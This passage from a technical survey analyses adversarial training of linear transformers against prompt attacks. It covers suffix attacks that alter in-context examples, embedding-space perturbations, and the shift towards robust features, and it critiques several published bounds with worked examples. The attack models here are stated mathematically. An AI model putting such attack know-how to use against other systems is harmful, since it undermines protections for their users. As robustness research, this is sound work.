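Fu and colleagues do not report the actual risk under attack, and a falling upper bound does not prove that the risk beneath it falls. A bound that drops from 2,800 to 240 would be consistent with a risk that rises from 5 to 200. In this case the risk can be worked out, because for the trained model the prediction depends on the shifts in a simple way. The attacker's best choice is to move every altered input by the full radius along the line of the query, in whichever direction makes the error worse. The error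 then has size

$$|e| + \frac{a\,\varepsilon\,\|x_q\|}{N+M_{\text{test}}}\sum_{i} |y_i|,$$

where $e$ is the error the model would make without any shifts and the sum runs over the altered examples. Averaging half the square of this over random prompts gives the figures in the table.

The risk falls from about 470 to 60 and then 22. Even when training includes no altered examples, the risk is far below the bound, partly because the surrogate's inequalities are loose. The proof of Theorem 2 also drops a negative term, but restoring it would lower the three bounds only to about 2,740, 220 and 60.

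### Comparison with a model that ignores its prompt

The zero predictor always outputs zero, so its error is the size of the query's true label and its risk is $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)/2$ under every attack, which is 10 in the worked case. Both adversarially trained models have a higher risk than this against 100 altered examples. Training improves them by moving them towards the zero predictor, but neither reaches it.

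Theorem 2 cannot show that a trained model beats the zero predictor. Because of the final $\Lambda$, the theorem's bound never falls below $2\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$, which is four times the zero predictor's actual risk. The bound also falls steadily as the multiplier shrinks, so a defender who chose a model by this bound alone would choose the zero predictor, whose output does not depend on the prompt.

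A better surrogate would not help in the worked case. Suppose training minimised the true risk over models that multiply the average of the $y_i x_i$ by a fixed matrix. Raising the multiplier slightly above zero makes the clean part of the prediction more accurate, but it also lets the attacker change the prediction. When the suffix has nine or more altered examples, the harm from the attack outweighs the gain in accuracy, and the best multiplier is exactly zero. Minimising the surrogate still gives a nonzero multiplier, because the surrogate separates the clean error from the attack and so leaves out the attacker's ability to add to whatever error the model already makes. As a result, the model trained on 10 altered examples has a risk of about 11 even against 10 altered examples, slightly worse than always answering zero.

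This weakness comes from the architecture, since the prompt contains enough information to answer perfectly. The labels have no noise and the attacker does not change the first 100 examples, so least squares on those examples would recover $w$ exactly, whatever the length of the suffix. A one-layer linear transformer cannot do this because it applies the same rule to every example. The only defence it can learn is to reduce the influence of all the examples together.

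A chat model could also learn to discount a suspicious suffix while still following the rest of the prompt, which would make it more robust for a different reason from the one in these theorems. Shrinkage could still contribute to chat models' robustness. Experiments can test this, because a model protected by shrinkage should also make less use of non-adversarial examples in its prompt.

### Does the square-root rule hold?

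The rule that training suffixes need only be of order $\sqrt{M}$ applies to the last term of Corollary 1. If $M_{\text{train}}$ equals $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}$, that term no longer depends directly on the length of the attack, but it is still of order $N^2$. The corollary also requires suffix length to be at most of order $N$, so prompts must eventually get longer as attacks do, and the term grows instead of staying constant.

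Following the rule gives little protection in a larger version of the worked case. Here $d$ and $\varepsilon^2$ are still 20, but there are 10,000 clean examples and the test uses 10,000 altered ones. The rule implies that 100 altered examples in training should be enough. But they make up only 1% of the training prompt, so $\varepsilon^2\psi$ is 0.04 and the multiplier is 0.96, close to the 0.998 of ordinary training. The actual risk under attack is about 590, compared with 640 without adversarial training and 10 for the zero predictor.

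The attacker's share of the training prompt matters more than the square root of the attack's length. When $\Lambda = I$ and $\varepsilon^2 = d$, the penalty equals $d^2$ times the square of that share. The penalty starts to matter when the share is about $1/d$, or 5% in these examples. Reaching that share takes about five altered examples alongside 100 clean ones, but more than 500 alongside 10,000. To keep the corollary's last term constant as prompts get longer, $M_{\text{train}}$ would have to grow like $\sqrt{N M_{\text{test}}}$, which is at least $M_{\text{test}}$ whenever the test attack is no longer than the clean prompt.

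Part of the original claim still holds. At a fixed prompt length, training on a suffix that takes up 10% of the training prompt can greatly reduce the damage from one that takes up half of the test prompt. The formulas support training on attacks several times shorter than those expected in use, but they do not support a square-root law for attacks of unlimited length.

### Other guarantees for in-context learning under attack

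Several other groups have proved bounds for in-context learning with an adversary, though most do not address what adversarial training changes. *Impact of Positional Encoding* (He and Xing, 2025) studies a one-layer transformer that keeps the softmax. The attacker may alter the inputs of all the examples and the query, within a limit on the total change. The paper bounds the gap between a model's error on its training prompts and its error on new ones, and finds that the bound is larger when the model also learns an encoding of each example's position. A model with a small gap is not necessarily robust, because its error can be high on both sets of prompts.

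Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, consider an adversary who chooses which tasks the model faces. The examples in each prompt are honest, but the hidden vectors $w$ come from a different distribution from the expected one. The adversary's budget $\rho$ limits the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one into the other. The bound on the worst-case risk is

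$$R_\rho \le R_0 + C_1\,\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{N}} + O\Big(\frac{1}{N}\Big),$$

where $R_0$ is the risk on the expected tasks, $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $\rho$, $m$ or $N$, and $m$ is the dimension of each attention head, a measure of the model's capacity. The shift that a model can tolerate then grows at least like $\sqrt{m}$, and the number of extra examples needed to offset a shift grows like $\rho^2$.

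This result should be treated with caution, because its proof assumes that a trained linear layer performs exact ridge regression, inverting a new matrix for each prompt. That conflicts with Theorem 1 above and with the theorem of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett from the previous section, in which training fixes one matrix for all prompts. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ also comes from a separate assumption about how a model's sensitivity scales with the size of its heads, not from the ridge formula, which does not contain $m$. Even if the bound is right, it concerns models with no adversarial training and prompts with no altered examples, so it cannot explain why training on short suffixes helps.

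A result that bears more directly on adversarial training comes from Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*. The examples in the prompt are clean, and the attacker perturbs the query. The task is to tell apart two classes whose inputs form Gaussian clouds around $\mu$ and $-\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$, after a random rotation that differs from task to task. Without an attack, the best rule weights the inputs by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Against an attacker with radius $r$, smaller than the length of $\mu$, the best weights are

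$$(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \text{where } \tau \text{ solves } \; \tau\,\big\|(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu\big\| = r.$$

The attack again adds a ridge-like term, which grows with the radius. Kumano proved that a sufficiently deep linear transformer, adversarially trained on enough tasks, learns to apply this rule to new tasks from clean examples alone. As the number of examples grows, the transformer's error under attack approaches the lowest any classifier could achieve. Ordinary training does not reach that error even with unlimited data.

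The ridge term produces this gain by changing how much weight the model gives each direction relative to the others, so it would make no difference if all directions were equally noisy. Moving towards the zero predictor cannot account for the gain, because a classifier uses only the sign of its output, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor leaves that sign unchanged. However, the robust model can be less accurate on clean queries and needs more examples. Kumano's theorem covers attacks on the query rather than on the examples before it, so it does not show that the same benefit extends to adversarial suffixes.

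## Theory: why perturbing embeddings can protect against attacks written in text

Continuous adversarial training shifts token embeddings to points that match no token, yet the trained models resist attacks made of ordinary tokens. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) made text classifiers more accurate by perturbing their word embeddings. They proposed this only as a way to help the classifier generalise, not as a defence, because an attacker who supplies words presumably cannot reach the embedding layer. The method in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) brought the perturbations closer to text by allowing only shifts towards the embeddings of real words, so that people could read each shift as a word substitution.

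Chat models gain robustness to text attacks even without that restriction. Xhonneux and colleagues compared versions of Gemma and found a correlation of 0.99 between the models' loss under embedding attacks and their loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they compared only four models, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

Fu and Wang proposed the first theoretical explanation. In their model, a change to the input can affect the prediction only by changing an embedding. If the prediction changes little when the embeddings change, it should therefore also change little when the input changes, provided the embedding layer does not magnify the input changes too much.

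### A linear transformer with an embedding layer

The task is the same linear regression as before, with $N$ examples in each prompt. Before the attention layer, the model now multiplies every input by a trainable embedding matrix $W_E$, which turns a vector of $d_0$ entries into one of $d$ entries, and leaves the labels unchanged. A chat model's embedding layer works in a similar way. If each token is a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, multiplying that vector by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding.

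In training, the attacker adds a vector no longer than $\varepsilon$ to the embedding of every example. In testing, the attacker uses the suffix attack of Fu and colleagues and shifts the inputs of the last $M$ examples by up to $\rho$ each. The query stays clean in both cases. Fu and Wang again minimise a surrogate loss, and for a given $W_E$ the trained model predicts

$$\hat y = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} A\, x_q, \qquad A = W_E^\top\big(W_E \Gamma \Lambda W_E^\top + \varepsilon^2 \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\, I\big)^{-1} W_E \Lambda,$$

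where $\Gamma = \Lambda + (\Lambda + \operatorname{tr}(\Lambda) I)/N$ is the matrix from ordinary training. If $W_E$ is the identity, this is the formula from the previous section for an attacker who alters every example in the training prompt. The model still takes one preconditioned gradient step, and $\varepsilon$ still adds a ridge-like term that shrinks the weights.

### How input changes become embedding changes

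An input change $\delta$ changes the embedding by $W_E\delta$. The singular values of $W_E$ measure how much it stretches or shrinks such a change. A matrix turns a circle of unit vectors into an ellipse, and its singular values are the distances from the centre to the ellipse's farthest and nearest points. Take

$$W_E = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It sends $(1, 1)$ to $(3, 3)$, which is three times as long, and leaves $(1, -1)$ unchanged. Its singular values are 3 and 1, and it stretches every other direction by a factor between these two.

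Suppose training uses $\varepsilon = 0.6$ and the test attacker can move each input by at most $\rho = 0.2$. An input change can then move an embedding by at most $3 \times 0.2 = 0.6$, so the embedding attack used in training can produce every embedding change that the test attacker can. In general, if $\sigma_{\max}\rho \le \varepsilon$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value, the loss under the input attack is no higher than the loss under the embedding attack. This argument does not require attention to be linear.

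The radius that Xhonneux and colleagues report is too small to cover realistic token swaps. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are $\sqrt 2$ times that length apart, which is 14 to 28 times the radius. The linear transformer extends the protection to larger changes because its prediction is linear in the examples' embeddings. If a shift of length $\varepsilon$ moves the prediction slightly, making the same shift 20 times as long moves it exactly 20 times as far. A chat model is not linear, so its response could jump outside the radius. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit on the size of the embedding attack, the attack broke all their models, including the adversarially trained ones.

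### The roles of the radius and the singular values

When $\Lambda = I$, the trained model treats each singular direction separately. In a direction with singular value $\sigma$, it multiplies the average of the $y_i x_i$ by

$$a(\sigma) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma\sigma^2 + d_0\varepsilon^2} = \frac{1}{\gamma + d_0(\varepsilon/\sigma)^2}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{d_0+1}{N}.$$

Training with radius $\varepsilon$ on the embeddings thus has the same effect as training with radius $\varepsilon/\sigma$ on the inputs. A larger $\varepsilon$ lowers the multiplier in every direction. The table shows how the effect varies with $\sigma$ when $d_0 = 2$, $N = 30$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Ordinary training would give a multiplier of 0.91 in every direction.

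| Singular value $\sigma$ | Equivalent radius on the inputs | Multiplier | Share of the ordinary multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 35% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 98% |

When the embedding layer has a singular value of 10, it magnifies input changes tenfold, so a training attack of radius 1 corresponds to an input change of only 0.1. Training against such a small change leaves the model nearly as sensitive to its inputs as ordinary training does. When the singular value is 0.1, the same attack corresponds to an input change of 10, about seven times the typical length of an input, and the model learns to almost ignore the corresponding direction. This makes attacks in that direction ineffective, but it also discards the information the examples carry there.

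### The robust bound

For embeddings with no more entries than the inputs ($d \le d_0$), Fu and Wang's Theorem 2 bounds the trained model's robust risk under the suffix attack by

$$O\left(\Big(1 + \frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^d \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \varepsilon^4}\right) + O(1).$$

Here $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. The radius $\varepsilon$ of the embedding attack appears only in the denominator, so the bound on the risk under input attacks falls as $\varepsilon$ rises. Fu and Wang take this to explain why continuous adversarial training works. They also conclude that a robust model should have an embedding matrix whose singular values are neither too large nor too small.

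The factor $M\rho^2/N^2$ should be $M^2\rho^2/N^2$, because the proof drops a factor of $M$ when it bounds the combined effect of the shifts. The squared error therefore grows with the square of the attacker's share of the prompt, as in the theory of short suffixes. Long attacks are much more damaging than the theorem implies, but the dependence on $\varepsilon$ is unchanged.

This bound, like the one for short suffixes, cannot show that the trained model has lower risk than the zero predictor, because its $O(1)$ term contains $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$, which is twice the zero predictor's risk.

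The advice about small singular values comes from the way the proof simplifies the formula. With $\Lambda = I$, the average squared shift that a given attack causes is proportional to $\sum_i a(\sigma_i)^2$, which can be called the model's sensitivity. The proof replaces this sum with

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{(\gamma\sigma_{\min}^2 + d_0\varepsilon^2)^2},$$

and so divides the contribution of every direction by a denominator that belongs to the smallest singular value. The next table compares this factor with the sensitivity for three embedding matrices, with the other settings as before. The last column gives the risk without an attack, which is 1 for the zero predictor.

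| Singular values | Factor in the bound | Actual sensitivity | Risk on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 and 0.1 | 20 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 1.55 and 1.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

Reducing one singular value from 3 to 0.1 halves the attacker's influence, because the model stops using one of its two directions, even though the factor in the bound rises from 1.14 to 20, which suggests a serious loss of robustness. The model also becomes less accurate on clean prompts. Under a weak attack, this loss can outweigh the gain in robustness and raise the total risk, but under a strong enough attack, the matrix with the tiny singular value is safer. Very large singular values do make the model more vulnerable, as the bound suggests, but at most as vulnerable as a model with ordinary training.

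### Can the model escape by enlarging its embeddings?

The bound falls as $\varepsilon$ rises only if the singular values of $W_E$ stay the same. But $W_E$ is trainable, so its singular values may depend on $\varepsilon$. If they grew in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the fraction in the bound would not change.

Training can lower the surrogate's penalty by enlarging the embeddings. Suppose we multiply $W_E$ by $s$ and divide the key-query block, the part of the attention weights that compares embeddings with one another, by $s^2$. A clean prediction uses $W_E$ twice, once for the examples and once for the query, and the key-query block once. The factors cancel, so clean predictions and the effects of input attacks stay the same. A shift added directly to an example's embedding skips one of the two multiplications by $W_E$, so its effect is divided by $s$ and the surrogate's penalty by $s^2$.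 With $s = 10$, the penalty falls by 99%, but the model is just as vulnerable to input attacks. Further training can then raise the multiplier towards its ordinary value, which makes the model more vulnerable.

Fu and Wang's proof overlooks this possibility because it treats as constant a term that contains $W_E$. With $\Lambda = I$, the lowest surrogate loss available for a given embedding matrix is

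$$2\Big(d_0 - \sum_i a(\sigma_i)\Big),$$

which falls whenever the singular values grow. No finite $W_E$ is therefore optimal, and the formula for the trained model describes the best attention weights for a given embedding matrix, not the end point of training all the weights together. If the embeddings kept growing in all $d_0$ directions, the model would approach the one that ordinary training produces, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$.

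The starting weights do not prevent this. Fu and Wang's assumption sets the initial attention weights but puts no limit on $W_E$. Nor does gradient flow. Write $K$ for the key-query block, $P$ for the surrogate's penalty and $\|\cdot\|^2$ for the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The scaling argument then implies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(\|W_E\|^2 - 2\|K\|^2\Big) = 4P.$$

As long as the penalty is positive, training enlarges the embeddings relative to the key-query block. For a positive $\varepsilon$, the penalty is zero only when the model ignores its prompt, so the weights could settle only at such a solution. Training from small, suitably chosen weights moves away from it, because using the examples lowers the loss.

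The escape is slow, however. With one-dimensional inputs and embeddings, the embedding weight eventually grows like the fourth root of training time, so doubling the weight takes 16 times as much training time. A model could therefore keep much of its protection if training ends early. To cover this case, the theorem would need to bound how far the embeddings move during training, which it does not do.

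In 2016, Miyato and colleagues pointed out that a model could make bounded perturbations insignificant by learning very large embeddings. They prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed mean and variance. *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) includes a similar step in its training method.

In both main experiments on chat models, the embeddings had little chance to grow. Xhonneux and colleagues trained only small matrices added to the linear layers, which left the embeddings unchanged. Fu and Wang did train the embedding layer, but for only 60 steps. In their runs with the regulariser described below, the mean singular value changed by less than 2% on every model. The proof doesn't rule out this escape, but there is little sign that it happened in these experiments.

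### From the bound to a regulariser

Fu and Wang used the bound to design an addition to the training loss, a regulariser that penalises unequal singular values:

$$\beta\sum_{i=1}^d (\sigma_i - \bar\sigma)^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the mean singular value and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this the variance, though strictly it is $d$ times the variance. Their reasoning is that it pulls large singular values down, which reduces the numerator of the bound, and small ones up, which increases the denominator.

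The argument can be made exact if the mean stays fixed. The sum of fourth powers is smallest when all the singular values are equal, and the smallest singular value is then as large as it can be. Equal values therefore minimise the fraction in the bound, giving

$$\frac{d\,\bar\sigma^4}{\bar\sigma^4 + \varepsilon^4},$$

and the penalty is zero in exactly this case. It addresses the spread between large and small singular values, which is also where the bound is loosest.

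The last two rows of the table above have the same mean, 1.55, so they show what the regulariser would do in this small model. Making the values equal cuts the factor in the bound from 20 to 0.54, but the actual sensitivity only from 0.57 to 0.54. The larger gain is on clean prompts, where the risk falls from 0.55 to 0.26. Here the regulariser mainly helps the model stay useful at a similar level of robustness, although Fu and Wang derived it from a bound on robustness. In their tests on six chat models, the regulariser improved utility on some and robustness on others.

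The penalty also does not prevent the model from enlarging all its embeddings together, because it is zero for any embedding matrix that stretches all directions equally, whether by a factor of 1 or 100. Preventing this requires a limit on the embeddings' overall size, such as the normalisation that Miyato and colleagues used, or a training radius that grows with the embeddings.

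## Theory: how adversarial training shifts a model towards robust features

In the theories of short suffixes and perturbed embeddings, adversarial training mainly makes a model less sensitive to every example in its prompt. It can also change which properties of the input the model relies on, an idea that comes from work on images. A photo of a cat contains a few cues that a small change to the pixels cannot hide, such as the shape of the ears. It also contains many cues that people overlook but that help predict the label, such as faint patterns in the texture.

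*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) made this distinction precise. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let a feature be any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is a robust feature if this still holds after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in S}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0.$$

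A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label on ordinary inputs but not on adversarially perturbed ones. The ordinary training loss does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features, so a model learns to use both. An attacker can then alter the non-robust features so that they favor a wrong label. This does not explain every attack, because some adversarial examples do not exploit non-robust features.

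### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) applied the idea to in-context learning. It adapted a data model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). Each input has $d$ features, including one strong feature that always equals the label $y$. Each of the others has the same sign as $y$ but a random size between 0 and $\lambda$, so its average is only $\lambda y/2$.

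Take $d = 20$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and consider a classifier that adds up all the features with equal weight and answers with the sign of the total. For an input labelled +1, the strong feature contributes 1 and the 19 weak ones contribute 0.05 each on average, for a total of 1.95. An attacker who lowers every feature by $\varepsilon$ lowers the total by $20\varepsilon$, so the average total reaches zero at

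$$\varepsilon = \frac{1 + (d-1)\lambda/2}{d} = \frac{1.95}{20} \approx 0.098.$$

An attack of this size changes the answer for about half of all inputs, and an attack of 0.12 changes it for almost all of them. At 0.12, the strong feature has dropped only from 1 to 0.88, but the weak ones have dropped from an average of 0.05 to −0.07 and point to the wrong label. A classifier that used only the strong feature would withstand any attack smaller than 1, but it would fail on a task where a different feature was the strong one.

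### What a one-layer transformer learns

Kumano and colleagues pretrain the model on prompts in which the strong feature's position changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to find it from the examples. The attacker leaves the $N$ labelled examples clean and shifts only the query, by up to $\varepsilon$ per feature. The suffix attack instead alters examples and leaves the query clean.

The model is again a one-layer linear transformer that outputs a weighted sum of the query's features, $\sum_j v_j x_{q,j}$. Let $s_n = y_n + \sum_i x_{n,i}$ be the sum of the label and all the features of example $n$. The weights that Kumano and colleagues derive simplify to the following.

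| Pretraining | Weight $v_j$ on the query's feature $j$ |
|---|---|
| Standard ($\varepsilon = 0$) | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_n^2$, the same for every feature |
| Adversarial ($\varepsilon \approx 0.098$) | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n s_n x_{n,j}$ |
| Strongly adversarial ($\varepsilon$ of about 0.94 or more) | 0 |

After standard pretraining, the examples in the prompt can only rescale the output. The model behaves like the equal-weight classifier above, and an attack of 0.098 per feature defeats it. Kumano and colleagues also found that adding adversarial examples to the prompt does not protect this model. The formula shows that no set of examples can change the relative weights, which is a simpler explanation than their suggestion that fixed examples may fail to counter newly generated attacks.

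After adversarial pretraining, the model gives more weight to a query feature if that feature was large and matched the label in the examples. With many examples, the strong feature gets a weight of 2.95 and each weak one gets 0.148, a ratio of about 20 to 1. An attack must now reach about 0.54 per feature to bring the average output to zero, which is more than five times the size used in training.

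The strongly adversarial model always predicts zero because, at that attack size, any nonzero weight would help the attacker more than it would help the correct answer. When the attack changes each feature by at most about 0.074, adversarial pretraining produces the same weights as standard pretraining and so adds no robustness. The theorem does not give the weights for the remaining attack sizes, so it establishes the robust solution at only one value of $\varepsilon$.

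These sudden changes come from the training objective. Kumano and colleagues maximise the average of the label times the output, and they restrict every trainable weight to between 0 and 1. Because this objective is linear in each weight matrix, the best weights are all either 0 or 1. The objective also makes standard training look worse than it needs to. In the regression theory, standard training with a squared error already produced a model that weights the query by an average of the $y_i x_i$, whereas here only adversarial pretraining produces something close to that.

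Later training can remove this kind of robustness. If someone fine-tunes the adversarially pretrained model on clean data from one task and updates only the key-query matrix, the best matrix is the standard one, and the model loses its robustness. Updating only the value matrix leaves the robust weights unchanged.

### Robustness on unseen tasks

Kumano and colleagues then analyzed theoretically how the pretrained weights perform on tasks unlike those in training. A new task may have $d_{\text{rob}}$ robust features of typical size $\alpha$ and $d_{\text{vul}}$ non-robust features of a smaller size $\beta$. The attack is about as large as the non-robust features.

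The standard model adds up the features, so its correct signal is $d_{\text{rob}}\alpha + d_{\text{vul}}\beta$ and the attacker can remove $(d_{\text{rob}} + d_{\text{vul}})\varepsilon$. The adversarially pretrained model multiplies each feature by roughly its own size, which changes the comparison to

$$d_{\text{rob}}\alpha^2 + d_{\text{vul}}\beta^2 \quad \text{against} \quad (d_{\text{rob}}\alpha + d_{\text{vul}}\beta)\,\varepsilon.$$

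Squaring the sizes favours the robust features because they are larger. Leaving out constant factors, the standard model becomes vulnerable once $d_{\text{vul}}$ exceeds $(\alpha/\beta)\,d_{\text{rob}}$, while the adversarially pretrained model stays robust until $d_{\text{vul}}$ reaches $(\alpha/\beta)^2 d_{\text{rob}}$. If robust features are 20 times as large as non-robust ones, the limits are 20 and 400 non-robust features for each robust one. With features of fixed size and an attack of exactly $2\beta$, the limits are 18 and 360.

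The adversarially pretrained model is also less vulnerable to attacks on features that carry no information. In a set of handwritten digits, for instance, the top-left pixel is always blank. The standard model gives it full weight, so an attacker can use it to change the answer. The adversarially pretrained model gives it no weight because the pixel is zero in every example.

The protection fails when non-robust features greatly outnumber robust ones. On the training tasks, the attack size at which pretraining produces a model that always outputs zero falls from 0.94 with 20 features to about 0.08 with 10,000. Answering with the sign of the query's largest feature would still be correct on these tasks under any attack of up to 0.5, but a one-layer linear transformer cannot compute this rule.

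The theorem about unseen tasks has two further weaknesses. First, it assumes that every useful feature correlates positively with the label. In real data many do not, so someone first has to flip their signs using the labels. Second, the theorem bounds only the expected margin, which is the average of the label times the output under attack. This average can be positive even when most answers are wrong. For example, a model with a margin of +10 on a fifth of its inputs and −1 on the rest has an average margin of 1.2 but misclassifies 80% of them.

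### The best rule for Gaussian tasks

Kumano's follow-up measures the error rate directly and allows features of any size. In the Gaussian-mixture tasks described earlier, with class means $\pm\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the best weights change from $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ to $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$ when an attacker can move the query by a distance of up to $\varepsilon$. For any weights $h$, the error under attack is

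$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu^\top h - \varepsilon\|h\|}{\sqrt{h^\top\Sigma h}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The numerator is the average signal minus the most that the attacker can remove, and the denominator is the noise.

Suppose $\mu = (1, 1)$ and $\Sigma = \operatorname{diag}(4, 0.25)$, so that both features carry the same signal but the first has four times the standard deviation of the second. The clean rule has weights $(0.25, 4)$, a ratio of 1 to 16. With $\tau = 1$, the robust rule has weights $(0.2, 0.8)$, a ratio of 1 to 4. The robust weight vector has length $\sqrt{0.68} \approx 0.825$, and because $\tau = 1$, the rule is optimal for an attack of the same size.

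The clean rule relies almost entirely on the second feature because that feature has little noise. An attacker can then use the whole budget on that feature and remove more than 80% of its signal. The robust rule spreads the weight more evenly, which lets in more noise but reduces what the attacker can gain from any one direction.

The table also includes a task closer to the contrast between robust and non-robust features. Its first feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.02, so it predicts the label very well on clean data, but a small shift reverses its prediction.

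| Task | Rule | Ratio of weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal signals, $\varepsilon = 0.825$ | Clean | 1 : 16 | 2.0% | 32% |
| Equal signals, $\varepsilon = 0.825$ | Robust | 1 : 4 | 3.9% | 29% |
| Strong and weak signal, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Clean | 1 : 62.5 | below 0.001% | almost 100% |
| Strong and weak signal, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | Robust | 4.9 : 1 | 2.1% | 15% |

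In the first task, the robust rule is less than four percentage points more accurate under attack and almost two points less accurate on clean queries. In the second, it makes a classifier that was useless under attack fairly good, with a similar loss of accuracy on clean queries. How much adversarial training can help therefore depends heavily on the data, and it helps most when the most predictive features are also the easiest to reverse.

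### Why depth matters

To apply such a rule, the transformer has to give different weights to directions with different amounts of noise. Kumano's theorem measures how hard this is by $r$, the number of distinct noise levels among the directions that carry any signal. If all directions are equally noisy, $r = 1$. Both tasks in the table have $r = 2$.

The theorem requires at least $r$ layers. With many examples, one layer can compute $\mu$ from the prompt, and each further layer can multiply by the covariance once more. A model with $L$ layers can therefore combine $\mu, \Sigma\mu, \dots, \Sigma^{L-1}\mu$. In the task with equal signals, one layer can only weight the features 1 to 1, which gives an error of 34% under attack. Two layers can also use $\Sigma\mu = (4, 0.25)$, and this is enough to build the robust rule exactly:

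$$0.84\,(1, 1) - 0.16\,(4, 0.25) = (0.2,\ 0.8).$$

The condition guarantees that the model can represent the best rule, but a model with fewer layers may come close. In Kumano's synthetic experiment with $r = 10$, a two-layer model was near the optimum.

### What training finds

A model that can represent the best rule might still not learn it. Kumano proved that the weights with the lowest adversarial training loss come close to it. With $T$ pretraining tasks and $N$ examples per prompt, the error under attack exceeds the lowest that any classifier could achieve by at most a constant times

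$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}.$$

The two terms add, so neither more pretraining tasks nor more examples in the prompt can make up for a shortage of the other. Halving the first term takes four times as many tasks, while halving the second takes twice as many examples.

Standard training cannot reach the best robust error when $r$ is at least 2, because it learns the clean rule even with unlimited data. The robust rule multiplies the clean rule's weight on each direction by $v/(v+\tau)$, where $v$ is the variance in that direction. This factor differs between directions with different variances, so the two rules point in different directions and the clean rule makes more errors under attack. When $r = 1$, the factor is the same for every direction, so standard training already reaches the best robust error.

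This proof assumes that training reaches the lowest loss, which gradient descent may not do. For two layers and $r \le 2$, Kumano also showed that gradient flow on the last key-query matrix reaches the best robust error, with an extra term in the bound that shrinks in proportion to training time.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) analyzes training in a different kind of model, a two-layer convolutional network for images. Each image consists of patches. A few patches contain a strong robust feature, and many contain a weak non-robust one. In the paper's simulation, the robust feature appears in one patch with strength 2, and the non-robust feature appears in fifteen patches with strength 1. Early in training, the network learns a feature at a rate that depends on the cube of its strength, summed over the patches. This sum is $2^3 = 8$ for the robust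 feature and $15 \times 1^3 = 15$ for the non-robust one, so under standard training the network learns the non-robust feature faster.

Adversarial training starts the same way. Once the network relies on the non-robust feature, the training attack, which can shift each input entry by up to 1.2, erases that feature, and the network stops learning it. The attack leaves the robust feature with a strength of at least 0.8, so the network keeps learning it. In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then began to rise. *Feature Purification* (2020) had already proved, for a different data model, that adversarial training can make the features of a ReLU network robust. The shift towards robust features therefore also occurs outside linear attention, although neither of these networks is a transformer.

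### How new are the unseen tasks?

The unseen tasks in Kumano's theorem share the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as the training tasks and differ only by a rotation, so the model can learn the noise levels during pretraining and only has to infer the orientation from the prompt.

A change in the noise levels could make the model much less accurate. Suppose a two-layer model has the fixed coefficients 0.84 and −0.16 from the calculation above, and is given a task in which the first feature has variance 9 instead of 4. It would give that feature a weight of −0.6, which has the wrong sign, and misclassify about 46% of clean queries, compared with about 2% for the best rule for that task. The guarantee is therefore much narrower than the phrase "unseen tasks" might suggest.

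### The cost in accuracy

A classifier that relies on robust features gives up some information, and Tsipras and colleagues proved that for some data no classifier can avoid this loss. In their data model, the strong feature matches the label only 95% of the time, while the many weak features together predict it almost perfectly. A classifier with 99% accuracy must therefore use the weak features when they conflict with the strong one.

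An attacker can exploit this by shifting every weak feature by twice its average, which makes all of them look as if they came from the other class. The attacked input then looks like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so an accurate classifier will assign it to that class. If the clean error is $\delta$, the accuracy under attack is at most $19\delta$, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data is at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both on clean data and under attack.

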